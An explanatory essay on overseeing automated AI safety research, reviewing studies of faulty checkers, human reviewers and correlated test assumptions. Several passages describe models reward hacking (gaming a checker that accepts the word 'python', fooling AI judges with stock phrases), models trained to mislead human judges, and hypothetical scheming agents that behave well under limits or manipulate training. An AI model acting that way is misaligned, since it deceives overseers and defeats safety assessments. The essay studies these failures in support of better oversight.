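Confidence is a particularly poor signal when the AI system makes the same mistake every time. Shi and colleagues asked each model every question five times. On unsafe household tasks, Sonnet gave the same wrong answer all five times in 39 cases that the people had judged correctly. A rule that chooses between Sonnet and the people by comparing how consistent each is will keep Sonnet's wrong answers in those cases.

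Perfect routing also sets too high a standard. If a person and an AI system each guess independently at random on a yes-or-no question, at least one of them will be right 75% of the time. Perfect routing would then appear to offer a gain of 25 points over either one alone, although both are only guessing. Some of the apparent gain in these experiments is probably luck of this kind, which no routing rule could capture.

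### Specialists who work together

None of these experiments tested a group of specialists in different subjects, like the three checkers of the drug report. Ought's judges were partial experts only because each saw a single step of an argument. The other three teams in the routing table recruited people through Prolific, a website for finding research participants. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that specialists might produce quite different results, especially on the science questions.

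The participants also never spoke to one another, so a judge who wondered how old the activists were could not ask someone who had read another part of the review. Researchers combined the participants' answers by a vote or a fixed rule, or had an AI system combine them. None of the experiments followed a fixed group that learned which of its verdicts had been wrong and changed how it worked.

These differences could help or hurt. A cardiologist has knowledge of heart tracings that does not come from the AI system, so they might be less persuaded than a layperson by a confident wrong answer. Talking to the chemist could supply a missing fact, but it could also spread one person's trust in the AI system to everybody else.

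Comparing specialists who work separately with specialists who can talk would take many hours of specialists' time. Researchers would need about 155 drug reports with wrong conclusions for each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one between 36.2% and 21.8%. If three specialists each spent an afternoon on every report, that would be 465 afternoons of work per condition, not counting any sound reports added to measure false alarms.

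## Errors that pass every separate check

The three checkers approved a drug with a dangerous impurity even though each had judged their own part correctly. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl, Pfau and Irving of the UK AI Security Institute explain how a similar failure could occur in research on whether a new AI system is safe to deploy.

Bowkis and colleagues consider a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps human researchers study the next one. The researchers want to know whether the new agent is *scheming*, or pursuing a hidden goal. They combine the evidence into an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the agent is not scheming. If the estimate is high enough, the developer deploys the agent, which then helps to assess its own successor. Bowkis and colleagues assume that the agents doing the research are not trying to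 sabotage it, but argue that the assessment could still be badly wrong and convince everyone who reviews it.

### How training spares hidden errors

Developers train AI systems partly by rewarding outputs that people approve. An error reduces the reward only if reviewers notice it, so training makes the errors they notice rarer.

Suppose a batch of reports contains 100 errors. Ninety are familiar ones, such as arithmetic slips, which reviewers catch 95% of the time. The other ten are unfamiliar ones, such as measuring the wrong thing in a study, which reviewers catch only 5% of the time. On average, reviewers miss 4.5 familiar errors and 9.5 unfamiliar ones, or 14% of the total. If training removes all the familiar errors but none of the unfamiliar ones, reviewers miss 95% of the errors that remain.

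The reports have improved, with 9.5 undetected errors per batch instead of 14. But the reviewers now know much less about what they are missing. They find about one error in every two batches. If they still believe they catch 86% of errors, they will estimate that a batch contains 0.6 errors, when it contains ten.

Training does more damage if it adds hard-to-spot errors than if it only leaves existing ones in place. A convincing wrong answer gets as much approval as a right one and may be easier to produce. If the ten hard-to-spot errors become forty, 38 escape detection, far more than before training.

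Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, studied how a faulty automatic checker affects training, using two small language models that were learning to add and subtract decimals. The researchers knew every right answer, so they could choose the checker's faults. When it made random mistakes, the models learned more slowly but ended up about as accurate as with a faultless checker. When it accepted any answer close to the right one, the models learned to give rough answers, and within about 50 of the 500 training steps it was accepting nearly all their wrong answers. When it accepted anything containing the word "python", the models learned to write code-like text followed by an arbitrary number, and their accuracy fell almost to zero.

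The checker's initial error rate did not predict the outcome well. A checker that tolerated inaccuracy only above or only below the right answer made fewer mistakes at first than one that tolerated both, but it led to worse results. Training did not make every kind of error more common, however. Habits that were rare at the start and usually accompanied wrong answers became even rarer, although the checker would have rewarded them.

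Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, review 58 studies of faulty automatic checkers and similarly conclude that whether a system can learn to exploit an error matters more than how often the checker makes it. In one study, stock opening phrases could fool an AI judge, and after training, 94% of the system's outputs consisted of "Thought Process:".

There is less evidence about human reviewers. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) trained models on signals meant to imitate human approval, then gave people a few minutes to judge each answer. On questions about long stories, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose after training from 41.0% to 65.1% with one signal and from 46.7% to 70.2% with another. The answers were hardly more accurate than before.

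Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the study's code and, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reported serious faults. The training program had cut the stories so short that about 87% of them lacked enough information to answer the question. The model that gave the rewards was never given the stories. When they supplied the full stories and used a newer model, its accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, with no sign that it was gaming the reward. They repeated only one of the three experiments, and without the human judges. They also accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people. Nobody has measured well how strong this effect is in ordinary training.

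The faulty setup is still relevant to partial experts because a judge who sees an argument but not the story behind it can reward only how plausible the argument sounds. Oversight that divides a task among people therefore needs a way to ensure that each person sees whatever information decides their question.

Improving a system can also make its errors harder to catch. In *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) had one AI checker mark school mathematics problems solved by models of different sizes. It accepted 12% of the smallest model's wrong answers but 55% of those from a model 28 times larger, whose mistakes were subtler. A larger model normally makes fewer mistakes, so the total number of wrong answers accepted may not rise. On harder problems, a stronger checker reduced the share of wrong answers accepted from 42% to about 5%, but it rejected 46%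 of all answers when only 39% were wrong. These results come from single runs by a company's researchers, so the exact figures may not replicate.

Some mistakes are hard to catch because no human colleague would make them. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that names a file "scheming_test.py", which could reveal the test to the model being tested. A reviewer who has only checked people's work might not think to read the file names.

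### Ten tests that share an assumption

An assessment can also go wrong when every piece of research in it is sound. Suppose a system is as likely to be unsafe as safe, and it passes ten tests. A safe system always passes, while an unsafe one passes each test half the time. Each pass halves the odds that the system is unsafe. After ten passes the odds are 1 to 1,024, or a probability of about 0.1%.

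Now suppose that all ten tests rely on the same assumption, for example that the system behaves the same way whether or not it can tell that it is being tested. There is a 20% chance that the assumption is false, and if it is, even an unsafe system passes every test. The chance that an unsafe system passes all ten is then

0.8 × (1/2)¹⁰ + 0.2 × 1 ≈ 0.201,

and the probability that the system is unsafe is 0.201/(1 + 0.201), or about 17%.

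| Tests passed | Probability that the system is unsafe, if nothing is shared | The same, with the shared assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 33% | 38% |
| 3 | 11% | 23% |
| 5 | 3% | 18% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 17% |
| 100 | Practically zero | 17% |

Checking each test separately cannot reveal the problem. Ten reviewers, one per test, could all know about the assumption and allow for it correctly. Each would work out that an unsafe system passes their test 60% of the time (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2). If the coordinator then multiplies the ten figures together, they get about a 0.6% chance that an unsafe system passes every test, and also about a 0.6% probability that this system is unsafe. The true probability that it is unsafe is 28 times higher, although no reviewer has made a mistake.

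The reviewers would report the same 60% if each test relied on a *different* assumption with its own 20% chance of being false, and the coordinator's answer would then be right. The two situations differ only in whether the ten reviewers doubt the same assumption, which nobody can tell by studying a single test, however carefully.

The ten passes are more likely if the assumption is false, so they should raise the probability that it is false from 20% to about 33%. More tests of the same kind would add almost nothing. But passing an eleventh test that did not rely on the assumption would reduce the probability that the system is unsafe from 17% to 9%. Evidence that cut the initial probability of a false assumption from 20% to 2% would reduce the probability that the system is unsafe to about 2%.

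The result depends on how much a false assumption helps an unsafe system pass each test. If it raised that chance only from 50% to 80%, the final probability would be about 2%. That is much lower than 17%, but still more than twenty times the 0.1% that the tests seem to support.

Bowkis and colleagues give a similar example without numbers, in which ten papers all rely on the persona selection model, a theory of why AI assistants might behave like humans. They also list other reasons why errors in findings could be correlated. Agents may share weights and training data, human reviewers may share biases, and whole fields may share methods.

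Experiments with AI judges support the point about shared training. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges assessed 1,000 items and provided as much evidence as about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. Two judges that differed only in their random training seed had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. A large team of agents copied from one model might therefore provide less independent evidence than its size suggests.

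Some dependencies do not show up even when someone compares the findings in pairs. If you toss two fair coins, knowing one coin's result does not help you predict the other's or whether the two match, but any two of these three facts determine the third. Research findings can be connected in the same way.

The connections can also change suddenly. Several papers might leave out *gradient hacking*, in which a model manipulates its own training, because no current model can do it. If the next model can, all those papers fail at once.

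### Parts that experts dispute, and answers nobody can safely test

Amplification and debate both end in small questions and assume that a person can answer each one correctly. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that safety research can always be divided into such questions. For example, researchers sometimes train a *model organism*, an AI system with a deliberate flaw, to study the flaw. They then have to judge how much an experiment on it reveals about a far more capable agent that nobody meant to make flawed. Experts who have read everything can still disagree about this.

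The cardiologist faces a milder version of the problem when deciding how far heart results in animals apply to people. Researchers can compare animal and human results for many past drugs, but nobody has a comparable record for AI systems more capable than any yet built.

When experts disagree, the group at least knows that a part is difficult, but experts can also be unanimous and wrong. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in the luminiferous aether, a medium thought to carry light waves. They gave it up only after Michelson and Morley's experiments of 1887 and Einstein's special theory of relativity in 1905. A vote among physicists in 1880 would probably have endorsed the aether, however many took part. Dividing the work would not have helped if every sub-task depended on the assumption that the aether existed.

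Physics recovered because physicists could test their ideas and survive being wrong. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (Griffin, 2026) describes a trade-off between how directly a test measures what matters and how safe the test is. Giving a drug to a patient directly tests what it does in the body, but the patient may die. A petri dish experiment avoids that risk but may not show how the drug acts in the body.

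In some fields the risk rises gradually. A developer who wants an AI system to make money can start with a virtual trading account, move to a real one, and finally let the system run a company. Failure costs more at each stage, but the developer survives it and learns from it. But the most direct way to test whether a very capable AI system is scheming is to deploy it where it could do serious harm. One safer substitute is to ask people whether the research looks good, but this misses the errors that people overlook.

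Our drug checkers are better off because the first human trial can be limited to a few volunteers on a low dose. A developer can likewise give a new agent limited access at first. But good behaviour under those limits is weak evidence of safety if a scheming agent would wait to misbehave until the limits were lifted.

When Egashira and colleagues replaced their faulty checker with a perfect one at every tenth training step, the models recovered most of the lost accuracy in the milder cases. Where accuracy had collapsed, the models needed the perfect checker at every second step. A developer assessing an agent for scheming has no perfect checker to use, even occasionally.

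How serious this is depends largely on how well lessons from today's systems apply to much more capable ones, which Griffin considers a central point of disagreement. If the lessons apply well, developers can learn from failures that do little damage. If not, they may discover a mistaken assessment only after deployment, when the agent is already helping to assess its successor.

### What might catch these errors

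Researchers have tested AI critics as one remedy, mostly on errors within single papers. They have done little testing of the proposals for handling evidence that depends on shared assumptions.

Bowkis and colleagues accept that dividing a question is useful if people can judge each part more easily than the whole, even when some parts remain contested. They leave open how often safety research questions can be divided this way. The parts were not easier to judge in the deception questions where Xu and colleagues' system strayed from what it was meant to decide. They are also not easier to judge in an obfuscated argument, where neither debater can find the false step. The ten tests show that the whole can be difficult even when each part is easy.

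A commenter on Griffin's post considers having a different expert vouch for each step, with a leading mathematician covering the mathematics and engineers the design, but "wouldn't bet the world on it". Carlsmith (2025) is more hopeful in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* He argues that much alignment research consists of ordinary experiments, and that people have a good record of evaluating ordinary science. He expects more trouble with conceptual questions, where people can do little except think about the answer, but suggests that automated experimental work could help with those too.

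Another response is to automate only the parts that people can measure. Anthropic cites Bowkis and colleagues' argument as one reason to begin with known failures that have public benchmarks, such as deception, so that a flawed human judgment does not decide the score. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) covers ten such failures. It acknowledges that benchmarks only stand in for behaviour in real use, and that its results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise. A benchmark can also become a shared assumption. If AI agents begin to design the benchmarks, as Bowkis and colleagues expect, a flaw in one will affect all the research that relies on it.

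AI critics could search for the errors that people miss. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through eleven AI systems or settings. The best caught 71 errors and the worst 30, but together they caught 93, so a varied set of critics is much better than any one of them. However, they tended to miss the same errors. If their misses had been independent, the chance of all eleven missing a given error would have been about 1 in 6,500, and together they would almost certainly have caught everything.

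All seven errors that every system missed were omissions. For instance, Litvak had deleted one paper's statement that it reported all its measures and exclusions. Without that statement, readers can't rule out that the researchers reported only the results they liked. An unstated assumption is also an omission, so critics that read one paper at a time may be worst at finding the errors that matter most here.

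Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, found a similar division between AI and human reviewers. AI systems wrote most of the comments on technical details such as formal mathematics and experiments. People wrote 80% of the comments about a paper as a whole or its novelty, and raised about nine such concerns per paper that no AI system mentioned. These figures count comments, some of which may be wrong. Still, they are a reason to have people assess the work as a whole rather than spend their time on details.

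Critics also raise false alarms, and somebody has to sort these from the real errors. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), human researchers confirmed 263 of the 316 mistakes an AI checker reported, or 83%. The checker caught only 60% of the mistakes the researchers had planted. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), most systems had low false-alarm rates overall, but the leading systems' complaints about mathematics were false 30% of the time for astrophysics papers and 67% of the time for machine-learning papers. A coordinator who cannot judge the mathematics has to send every such complaint to someone who can.

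If a developer then trains the system to satisfy the critics, selection starts again, and the surviving errors are those that both people and critics miss. As a precaution, the developer could keep some critics out of training and use them only for the final check. This would help less if those critics missed the same errors as the ones used in training.

The developer could also assign someone to look for dependencies between the findings, much as a planner could have assigned someone to study the impurity's effect on the heart. Bowkis and colleagues mention a proposal to map these dependencies with a *Bayesian belief network*, a diagram that links each finding to whatever it depends on and attaches probabilities to the links. In the example of the ten tests, the diagram would show one assumption with ten arrows from it, and the calculation would give 17% instead of 0.1%. But this works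 only for assumptions that someone thought to include. Someone must also estimate the probability that the assumption is false, which may be the kind of contested judgment that the group cannot make reliably.

A further proposal is for an AI agent to condense a large body of research into a few new studies that contain as much of its information as possible. A second agent would see only these studies and try to predict the conclusions of the original research, with better predictions earning a higher score. People could then read everything the assessment relied on and would have fewer connections between findings to work out.

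The score measures agreement with the original research, not truth. If ten papers share a false assumption, a condensed version that shares it could predict their conclusions perfectly. People might notice the assumption more easily in two studies than in two hundred, but only if the condensing agent states it. If an agent instead picked out the most important existing papers, people would also have to trust its choice.

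Developers would need to know how well these remedies work before relying on them. Bowkis and colleagues suggest an exercise in which one team has an agent hide errors in a set of papers and another team tries to find them with AI help. This would extend Litvak's test from single papers to a whole body of research. The hidden errors could include an assumption that ten papers share, and the researchers could count how often anyone identifies it.

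They also propose practising on questions that a specialist finds easy and other people find hard, because the specialist can supply the right answers. For example, the cardiologist and the statistician could use a new protocol to judge the chemistry in old drug reports, and the chemist could mark their verdicts. Researchers could then measure whether the protocol helps people judge work outside their own field. But they could not measure how often it misses errors that chemists also miss, because the marks would depend on the chemist's judgment.
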